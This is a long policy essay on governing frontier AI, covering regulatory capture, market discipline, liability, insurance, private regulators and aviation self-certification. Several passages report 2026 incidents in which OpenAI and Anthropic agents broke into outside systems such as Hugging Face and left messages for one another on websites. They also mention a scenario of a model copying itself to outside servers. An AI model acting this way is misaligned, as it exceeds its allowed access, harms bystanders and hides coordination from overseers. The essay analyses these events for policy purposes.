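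The midterm elections were a broader check on the industry. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also gained the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. State attorneys general can sue developers, as California's has done.

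Such a result is consistent with Stigler's theory. Voters ignore a policy when it affects them little and takes effort to understand, but they easily notice a data centre being built nearby. The result does not prove that the industry's money failed, since voters had other reasons to choose Democrats and companies can support both parties. An election also leaves the details of a law open, such as how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Legislators and agencies will settle those details later, when all developers but few voters are paying attention. Nvidia has already looked for lobbyists with Democratic connections.

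### Less regulation or better regulators

Some people conclude from this that governments should regulate less. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the risk of capture as one argument against a central government regulator for AI. Developers could capture the regulator, but so could lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and others whose business AI threatens, who would have reason to press it to hold AI back. In Peltzman's examples, even a useful rule can drive out small competitors.

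Others conclude that regulators need better protection. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI regulation is unusually prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms control most of the resources, but not all regulation is futile. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government, funding researchers independently of the industry and requiring more disclosure. Limits on who may sit on a regulator's board, as in the securities industry, serve the same purpose. Stigler thought it was useless to preach to commissioners, and that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and stop rewarding its members for serving the industry.

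Capture justifies abolishing a regulator only if the public would be better off without one, a condition Carpenter and Moss call strong capture. In weak capture, the industry dilutes the rules but the public is still better off with them.

The case for less regulation would be stronger if a rule drove small developers out of business and left accidents as common as before. SB 53 seems unlikely to have that effect, because its penalties don't apply to smaller developers. But it has been in force for less than a year, and later rules may burden newcomers more.

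The bank study offers some evidence that the same rules can work better under one kind of agency than another, which supports the case for better-designed regulators. Before the 1994 law, federal and state examiners supervised the same bank at the same time. When they began to alternate, still under the same rules, banks' scores improved compared with those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to more lenient supervision.

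A similar comparison is becoming possible for AI, because California, New York and the European Union supervise many of the same developers. If one authority regularly acted on incidents that the others did not, its funding, staffing or political position might explain why. Their legal powers now differ too much for a clean comparison, but legislators could make one possible by requiring two agencies with different sources of funding to assess the same model against the same rule and publish their results.

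## The case for letting competitive markets govern AI

People who think regulators will serve the industry's interests, or will never know enough to supervise it, often propose relying on competition instead. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) associates this position with Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who argues for "permissionless innovation". Companies would build and sell AI without asking for permission first, while the government enforced existing laws, such as those against hacking and fraud, and helped the industry set voluntary standards.

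Supporters argue that rules on a new technology depend on forecasts, and that regulators know too little to forecast well. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Winter and Bullock do not want to leave AI to the market, but they concede that the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet has worked out better. They also accept that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels.

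Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, adds that officials tend to judge a new danger more harshly than a familiar one. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which some policymakers want to ban even though the company says they are much safer than human drivers. Vague rules could similarly hold back safety work if they lead developers to keep to familiar training methods when an untested one would produce a safer model.

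Supporters also make Peltzman's point that rules can favour large companies. A $10 million compliance programme would cost a start-up with $50 million in sales a fifth of its revenue, but a developer with $50 billion only 0.02 percent. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Marar, 2026) cites a study which found that 33 percent fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the EU adopted its main privacy law. Its figure of $55 billion for the cost of California's privacy law is much weaker, because the number of businesses affected is put at anywhere from 15,643 to 570,066, so the average cost could be anything from $96,000 to $3.5 million.

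The last argument for competition is that when many developers compete, none of them can dictate prices or decide alone how AI develops. Frazier cites Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph in the nineteenth century, as a warning. In 1883 a critic pointed out that a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, while a ten-word one cost 38 cents in the United States, about three times as much per word. Governments also hesitate to punish a company that the public cannot do without.

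### How buyers can discipline a developer

Under market discipline, buyers who learn of a failure leave or demand better terms. The developer loses revenue and spends money on safety to win it back. A developer that foresees this will spend the money before anything goes wrong.

Buyers can impose much larger losses than most AI laws can. Anthropic would lose $850 million in three months if its sales fell 5 percent from the level it reported for the third quarter of 2026. That is 850 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation, and buyers could impose it without anyone having to prove a violation in court. A bank or hospital can also write safety terms into its contract, such as a right to audit the developer or to cancel after an incident.

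Frazier says this works only if buyers understand the risks of each product and can choose from a range of models that differ in safety, ability and price. It also depends on two conditions that Frazier doesn't list. The harm has to fall on buyers, who otherwise have little reason to leave, and failures have to be small enough for everyone to survive and learn from them.

### Buyers and bystanders

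Frazier thinks buyers are becoming better informed, partly because SB 53 makes developers disclose safety information. Some of the knowledge the market needs therefore comes from regulation. Compulsory disclosure has also worked in mining. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings.

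Buyers learned about the AI break-ins of 2026 late and in stages. After the first disclosures, independent investigators found ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Anthropic initially missed its fourth incident because it relied on an AI to search its records. OpenAI said the field still had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

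Market pressure is harder to apply to internal models. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so customers could punish OpenAI only by giving up its other products, which might have been working well.

Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's tests. Economists call a cost to people outside a transaction an externality, and competition gives a company little reason to reduce it. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That total does not show how serious each case was, but the organisations had not accepted the risk as part of a purchase.

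Defenders of markets can answer that harm to outsiders eventually costs a company money, through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. If such harm reliably became a financial risk, companies listed in the United States should disclose it in their filings, because they must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this idea by checking, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether the company responsible had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

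Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, a type of risk the filings did not mention.

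Disclosure has improved overall. Companies failed to disclose the relevant risk for 68 percent of incidents in 2022, but only 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, the share fell only from 99 percent before 2024 to 96 percent since. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot tell whether these harms cost the companies nothing or the companies failed to disclose a real cost. They think the first is more likely, since people harmed by discrimination or a privacy breach can sue, whereas no particular person has a claim when the quality of public information declines.

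AI comes closer to meeting the need for real alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 81 percent of 100 large companies surveyed used three or more families of models. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, ran the survey. Office workers can switch too. Techzine's *ChatGPT still dominates, but Gemini and Claude are gaining ground* reports that ChatGPT, which had almost no competition in offices in 2023, has lost a quarter of its market share there. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* compares the sector to a street fight. Frazier is less satisfied, because OpenAI holds about 60 percent of the consumer market.

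Still, customers switching developers improves safety only if some developer is noticeably safer. A customer who left OpenAI when it admitted the attack on Hugging Face would have learned nine days later that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems. Hugging Face was not attacked as a customer, so it could not respond by switching.

The market argument is weakest for rare catastrophes. If a careless practice creates a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, a developer that adopts it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. During that time, buyers see a cheaper or faster product with a clean record and a careful rival that charges more for no visible benefit, so they will probably choose the careless developer. Winter and Bullock make a related point about nuclear weapons, which nobody would leave to private buyers and sellers. They expect that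 an AI system with comparable military uses would also need some regulation, however strong the usual case for markets is.

People can learn some of the same lessons from near misses, such as the Hugging Face attack, with less damage. But other developers and their customers can learn from a near miss only if somebody discloses it, and the worst failures may not resemble the small ones.

### Two developers in a race

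A developer that wants to be careful may not be able to afford it. Suppose two developers share a market worth $10 billion a year in profit before safety costs. Thorough testing costs each of them $1 billion and delays its next model. If only one skips the testing, it releases first and takes 70 percent of the market.

Skipping is also risky. Each developer that does it adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that frightens customers away from AI in general and costs each developer $15 billion. The expected loss is therefore $1.5 billion to each of them for every developer that skips. In billions of dollars, they earn:

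| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4 each | A 0.5, B 5.5 |
| **A skips testing** | A 5.5, B 0.5 | 2 each |

A earns more by skipping the tests whether B tests (5.5 against 4) or skips (2 against 0.5). B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 2, although each would earn 4 if both tested. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though each developer would lose heavily from an accident. The table leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

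Customers can change the result. With these numbers, a developer gains by skipping tests only if its early release wins more than 55 percent of the market. If buyers' preference for the careful developer keeps its rival below that share, both will test. Anthropic has long hoped for a similar effect. Time's *Inside Anthropic* describes its theory of a "race to the top", in which a company that competes on safety pushes others to match it.

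A rule can also change the result. If skipping tests carried an expected penalty above $1.5 billion, testing would be the better choice for both developers, and each would end up $2 billion richer than without the rule. So a developer can sincerely want regulation and still skip tests until its rivals have to follow the same rule.

The figures are invented, and the dilemma disappears if testing is quick or buyers value it highly. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a similar problem. In February 2026, the month the company withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic faced "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

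More competitors could strengthen the temptation to release early, because a developer that does so can take customers from all of them. Frazier concedes that having more frontier developers may make loss of control or model theft more likely. He accepts this because he regards stagnation in a concentrated market as practically guaranteed. His examples, from telegraphs and medicines, show that concentration can do great harm, but they don't show that the harm is comparable to that of a catastrophe.

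### How customers and investors reacted

The break-ins of July 2026 gave buyers a good opportunity to punish careless developers, and many companies did become more cautious. Among surveyed companies that used autonomous agents, the share that either let them make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The timing fits a reaction to the break-ins, but the two figures cannot establish the cause.

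This caution applied to agents in general. In the two-developer example, the table already includes a loss of trust that hits both companies equally, and that loss does not stop either from skipping tests. That would change only if buyers moved from careless developers to careful ones, and there is little sign that they did. In August, 162 companies named their main platform for agents (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). OpenAI was the most popular, with 53, followed by Google with 39 and Anthropic with 18.

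A month gives customers little time to replace a platform, and OpenAI might have had more customers without the attack. But Anthropic, despite its own incidents, earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Any penalty its customers imposed was small compared with the growth in demand.

Investors have reacted strongly to some AI failures. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost more than $100 billion in market value as critics questioned its technical readiness in AI. But such doubts reflect a fear that a company is falling behind, which gives it reason to hurry. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices moved less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. That makes sense if investors had already allowed for the risk, but it also means that a company can reduce the market's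 reaction by issuing a general warning, without making anything safer.

Companies rarely tell shareholders about their incidents. Only 33 of the 1,901 incidents appeared in the filings of the company responsible. The study does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic because they were private companies and did not file such reports. OpenAI nonetheless had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

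Some companies did make changes after a failure. Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, so it is hard to credit competition alone.

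### What defenders of the market can reply

Reputation probably matters more to a developer that sells to businesses than to one that sells to the public. A bank, for example, has lawyers, security staff and a lot to lose from a leak. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the software company towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Amodei argues that selling to businesses also avoids the incentive to make products addictive, which arises when consumer products depend on advertising.

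The same article reports that Claude won business customers largely because it was better at their work, above all at writing code. Companies were willing to pay more for a small gain in accuracy. They trust a model that follows instructions, keeps secrets and seldom invents facts, because such a model is safer for them to use. They have much less reason to ask whether the developer's unreleased models might attack somebody else, or whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon.

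Defenders can also say that critics apply a double standard, because if customers do not understand frontier models, officials may not either. Frazier and Marar are right to worry about detailed technical rules. For example, a law requiring developers to train models on cases similar to those in a test would have tied them to the weaker of the methods that Kutasov and colleagues compared.

But the objection is weaker against a duty to report incidents or let an outside expert test a model, since neither requires officials to know in advance how to make AI safe. Winter and Bullock would start with these duties. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but reduce the knowledge problem by spending freely on expertise, information and legal powers, because building an agency takes years. An unprepared government, they argue, is more likely to regulate clumsily in a crisis, which should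 also concern supporters of free markets.

### Why some market power might help

Frazier wants government to bring more developers to the frontier, with public data, shared research and cheap access to computing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think the market is already competitive enough. Only about four companies build the best models, but others offer something nearly as good about six months later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. About a year later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million.

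They attribute this to two features of the technology. First, training methods improve so fast that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Second, returns to scale diminish. Doubling a model's performance takes far more than twice the computing power, so a company can come close to the frontier for a fraction of what the leader spends. Prices have fallen accordingly. Between January and August 2025, the price of sending text to OpenAI's best public model fell to an eighth of what it had been.

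Too much competition can discourage invention, because companies have little reason to fund an expensive new model if rivals can copy it at once. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argued that innovation is greatest when companies face real rivals but can still profit from an advance. A lead of a few months may provide about the right reward. If so, breaking up the leading developers or controlling their prices could leave customers with worse models.

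This argument is about innovation and prices, and its implications for safety are mixed. A developer with comfortable profits can afford to test for longer. But if its advantage over rivals lasts only six months, a three-month delay for testing could use up half of it. Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which each leading developer takes in $10 trillion a year and keeps 1 percent as profit. In that market, a developer that spent an extra 1 percent of its revenue on safety, while its rivals did not, would lose its entire profit.

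Goldstein and Salib write that governments "can and should" regulate the serious risks that AI creates for society, including its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. They do not expect competition to solve these problems, but they object to treating market power as the main danger.

### Conservative critics

In the United States, some on the right also oppose relying on the market. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, calls a "do nothing" policy dangerous in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). His main precedent is social media, where he says late regulation let a few companies entrench themselves and do nearly irreversible harm. He also points to chatbots that form romantic attachments with children. That harm falls on the product's users, so it is not an externality in the usual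 sense, but children can hardly be the informed buyers Frazier has in mind.

More than 60 of Trump's allies urged him to require testing and approval of powerful AI models before release, according to The American Conservative. On 21 May 2026 he instead called off a planned order that would have set up only a voluntary scheme, saying he did not want to weaken America's lead in AI. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* describes the strain on the Republican Party's free-market wing.

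Thayer opposes "heavy-handed regulation" and asks for clear rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. Frazier takes a similar view of transparency, and counts on disclosures under SB 53 to inform buyers. A rule requiring developers to report break-ins by their unreleased models would fit both arguments, because customers cannot punish failures they don't know about.

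## Liability, insurance and licensed private regulators

Competition gives developers little reason to protect bystanders, but the state can change that by making developers pay for the harm they cause. It can also require them to insure against that harm or to hire a government-licensed private regulator.

### How paying for harm produces care

Suppose a developer's agents could escape from a test and do $2 billion of damage to other companies. The developer can choose one of three levels of monitoring. The amounts below are in millions of dollars a year.

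| Monitoring | Cost of monitoring | Chance of accident | Expected total cost if the developer pays for all damage | Expected total cost if it can pay only $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 200 | 50 |
| Basic | 40 | 4% | 120 | 60 |
| Thorough | 100 | 2% | 140 | 110 |

A developer that has to pay for all the damage chooses basic monitoring, which is also best for society because thorough monitoring would cost another $60 million and prevent only $40 million of expected harm. No official has to work out the right level of monitoring. But if bankruptcy or a legal cap limits the payment to $500 million, the developer saves money by not monitoring at all. A $300 million accident falls below that limit, so liability still gives developers enough reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but too little to prevent the largest ones.

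The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In theory, the law requires any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. A court applying that test would require basic monitoring here, and a developer that provided it would owe nothing after an accident.

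Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability when the developer has limited assets. If the developer has $500 million to lose, it can spend $40 million on basic monitoring and avoid an expected liability of $50 million under negligence, so it monitors. Under strict liability, the same spending reduces its expected liability by only $30 million, so it would not monitor. With less than $400 million to lose, it would skip monitoring under either rule.

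Under a negligence rule, victims bear the losses from accidents that happen despite reasonable care, so a careful developer has no reason to run dangerous tests less often. Courts must also decide how much care is reasonable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in practice they tend to compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If no frontier developer monitors its tests well, poor monitoring may pass as reasonable.

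Trout favours making developers alone strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow class of AI catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, so a company would gain less from hiding evidence of it. They would still have to prove which company's system harmed them.

### What an insurer does

Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it in several ways, most directly through the price they charge for coverage.

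Suppose the law required the developer in the table to insure against the full $2 billion. An insurer would expect to pay out $200 million a year if the developer did no monitoring and $80 million if it did basic monitoring. If the premium reflects the difference, the developer saves $120 million in premiums by spending $40 million on monitoring, even though it could never have paid for the accident on its own. This works only if the insurer can tell good monitoring from bad. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium for both, and better monitoring no longer saves the developer money.

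Insurers inspect their clients and set conditions for cover. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers who visit the plants, and it charges more for those that do badly. Many insurers that cover hacking losses require clients to use a second login step besides a password. An AI insurer could similarly require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

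Before offering cover, insurers already ask AI companies for test results and records of human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). An insurer may later treat a careless answer as a binding promise and refuse to pay a claim. It can also refuse to cover the company.

Insurers' efforts to reduce risk have had mixed results. Trout cites a study of American drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer. Other insurers have reduced claims without reducing harm. Some taught employers how to avoid discrimination suits but did little about discrimination, and some cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information.

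### When insurance reduces risk

Trout examines when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research. Insurers can correct a company's incentives only if something is already distorting them. Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare catastrophes that hurt bystanders, since customers already press companies to prevent harm to customers.

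The insurer must then have good reason to work at making its clients safer. Insurance staff told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, do best. Fierce competition can discourage this work, because a rival can poach a client that another insurer has paid to make safer. Clear, strict and stable liability law helps insurers set prices and leaves less room for legal manoeuvring.

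Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce harm.

Insurers can also price a rare disaster if they have thought of it. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected one serious reactor accident in about 400 years of operation. A report commissioned by the US government had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth. But before the 11 September 2001 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

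An escape by an AI system is now a foreseeable disaster. Trout's examples, published in December 2025, include a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something similar but milder.

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI much safer but will not do so unless governments intervene. Trout worries more about the race for market share and overconfident founders than about bankruptcy. Developers also have too little reason to pay for safety research, because their rivals share the benefit. As for bankruptcy, commercial insurers could cover one company for about $20 billion at most, which the largest technology companies could pay themselves. A bill that size might have bankrupted Anthropic in 2025, but the company now takes in that much in less than four months.

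The study recommends requiring a few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes. A developer could not use a "captive", an insurance company that it owns. Since insurers would probably refuse to write such policies, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers create a pool if the developers didn't. Trout thinks a broad mandate for policies of about $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would put less effort into each policy.

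Even the better mandate would put only modest financial pressure on a rich developer. At 10 percent of the amount covered, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic takes in each day. A discount for good safety work would be smaller still. An insurer would have much more effect by refusing cover, because the developer could not legally operate without it. That power would make the insurer close to a licensing authority. But Trout calls stopping AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory", and a government that shared this view would be under pressure to find the developer another insurer.

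### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

So far insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Its definition covers any trained model that can create "content or responses", including text and code (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). State regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers (LaPorte, 2026, *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*).

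Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once regulators approve it. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its own, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In July, neither the lawyer nor the Verisk executive interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) knew how widely insurers would adopt AI exclusions. Many older policies may still cover harm from AI because nobody thought to exclude it.

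Insurers mainly fear many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's error (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and each year each client has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the clients use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years but has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion.

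A few insurers sell policies for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, says George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

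Some of the new policies cover a model only if the client has declared it and uses it for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the client cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

Insurers often run simulated tests before selling these policies, so a developer that buys one gets a kind of outside audit. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $2 billion one, so it has little reason to look for dangers that could turn the smaller accident into the larger.

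### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar shortage in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what operators could owe after an accident and required them to carry insurance. Congress has since extended the act to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

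The cover has two layers. Operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the covered reactors share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors, so the two layers total about $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* gives a total of more than $16 billion, which probably includes a 5 percent surcharge that operators may also have to pay. If damages exceed the limit, Congress must review the accident and act to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Report 109-99*), but the act does not specify who would pay.

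The scheme does more to compensate victims than to punish a careless operator. After a $10 billion accident, private insurance would pay $500 million and operators would owe about $100 million for each reactor they run. The charge for the reactor that had the accident would be the same as for any other, about 1 percent of the damage, although its owner would probably lose the plant as well. But because every operator would have to pay, each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants, and so to support the industry's system of peer inspection.

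An AI version of the second layer would have far fewer contributors. If four frontier developers had to supply $15 billion between them, each would owe $3.75 billion. The richest could afford that, and the prospect of having to pay might make the developers care about one another's safety. But they compete for the same customers, so they would be reluctant to show each other their models.

The nuclear scheme also depends on licensing. An operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, and the U.S. Code (2018) requires the commission to make its licensees carry liability cover. American developers need no licence to train a model. For a similar scheme in AI, Congress would have to give some agency the power to stop an uninsured developer, and decide who pays when a disaster exceeds the limit. Some industry officials already want a government backstop for AI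 liability. A backstop with no charge or safety conditions would transfer the largest risks to taxpayers.

### Hiring a private regulator

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments decide what results regulation must achieve and license private companies to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these private regulators but could choose which one and switch later. The private regulator would write detailed requirements, monitor its clients and, with government authorisation, fine them. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

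One of their examples is the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose methods give high confidence that a model would not make terrorists more capable of producing such weapons. The experts would check the licensees often at first and add numerical standards as they learned more.

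Hadfield and Clark think that governments are bad at inventing the technology needed to regulate AI, and that developers invent it for their own purposes. A market for regulation would pay independent companies to invent it. A company that found a faster way to reach the required result would win clients, and investors could back several methods at once. The government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 developers. Private regulators would also have an incentive to expose rivals that cheat.

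The same competition can make private regulators lenient. Suppose strict tests delay a model two months longer than lax ones, and each month is worth $250 million to the developer. A lax regulator then saves its client $500 million, probably far more than any difference in fees. A private regulator must fear losing its licence if it is to stay strict. If the licence is worth $100 million in future profits and leniency would bring in $30 million of extra business, the government has to catch and expel lenient regulators more than 30 percent of the time to deter leniency.

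An insurer that misjudges a client has to pay for the accident, whereas a private regulator may lose only its licence. Credit rating agencies, which Hadfield and Clark cite as a warning, risked even less before the 2008 financial crisis, because the law shielded them from liability and no government agency formally supervised them.

There may also be too few frontier AI developers to support several competing private regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three would not be enough. Even with four, a regulator that offended one could lose a quarter of its possible clients.

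### What the licensing agency must measure

The government can revoke a licence fairly only if it can tell whether the private regulator is achieving the required result. It can judge this for driverless cars by counting accidents, but catastrophes are too rare for a count to be reliable. If a private regulator supervised four developers for five years, and each had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, there would still be a 36 percent chance of no disasters.

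The licensing agency would therefore need tests of its own. It could give every licensee a model in which it had hidden a dangerous ability, and see which licensees found it. It could also repeat some of the licensees' tests on real models. For this it would need access to those models and specialists to examine them, both of which regulators already find hard to get. Hadfield and Clark concede that their proposal cannot remove the need for public money and expertise, or supply the political will to regulate.

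### What still depends on public enforcement

Liability needs public rules on keeping records and reporting incidents, because without them victims like Hugging Face may never learn who harmed them. Courts also need the power to order precautions in advance against disasters too large for the developer to pay for.

Compulsory insurance would need an authority to check that each developer has real cover and that the insurer has enough money to pay claims. Trout would require insurers to have a high credit rating, partly so that they could resist pressure from developers to charge too little. The state would also have to run the agency that licenses private regulators and protect it from the industry's influence.

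Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to buy insurance or hire a private regulator. Lawmakers would have to add such a requirement, and those in California would also have to set a penalty large enough to make compliance worthwhile.

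## Aviation: manufacturers that certify their own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees decide, on its behalf, whether much of an aircraft meets the safety rules. Hadfield and Clark's proposal requires more separation, because the private regulator is a different company from the developer it supervises.

### Who signs for the regulator

A new airliner model needs a type certificate, which approves its design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Before a model can get its type certificate, somebody has to check every system against the rules that apply to it.

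"Authorised representatives" do much of this work, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had about 1,500 of them. They act for the FAA when they test a system or sign that it complies, but Boeing selects, pays and supervises them. The FAA issues the type certificate, is supposed to review the riskiest systems itself, and remains responsible for the result.

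Congress allows this because the FAA cannot match the manufacturers' expertise. The agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026). Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. In theory, delegating routine checks frees the regulator's engineers to study whatever is new or dangerous, but the FAA has delegated most of the work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

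The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the present system, it authorises the company, and the company appoints the representatives. The FAA created this system in 2005 and fully introduced it in 2009. At Boeing, managers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This saved the FAA from answering many enquiries, but it also meant a worried engineer had to go through the company. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives.

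### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

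The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Boeing had been more careful with an earlier version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

Aviation engineers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" one should occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, that allows about 30 major failures a year and about one catastrophic failure every 330 years.

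Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which let it rely on a single sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic".

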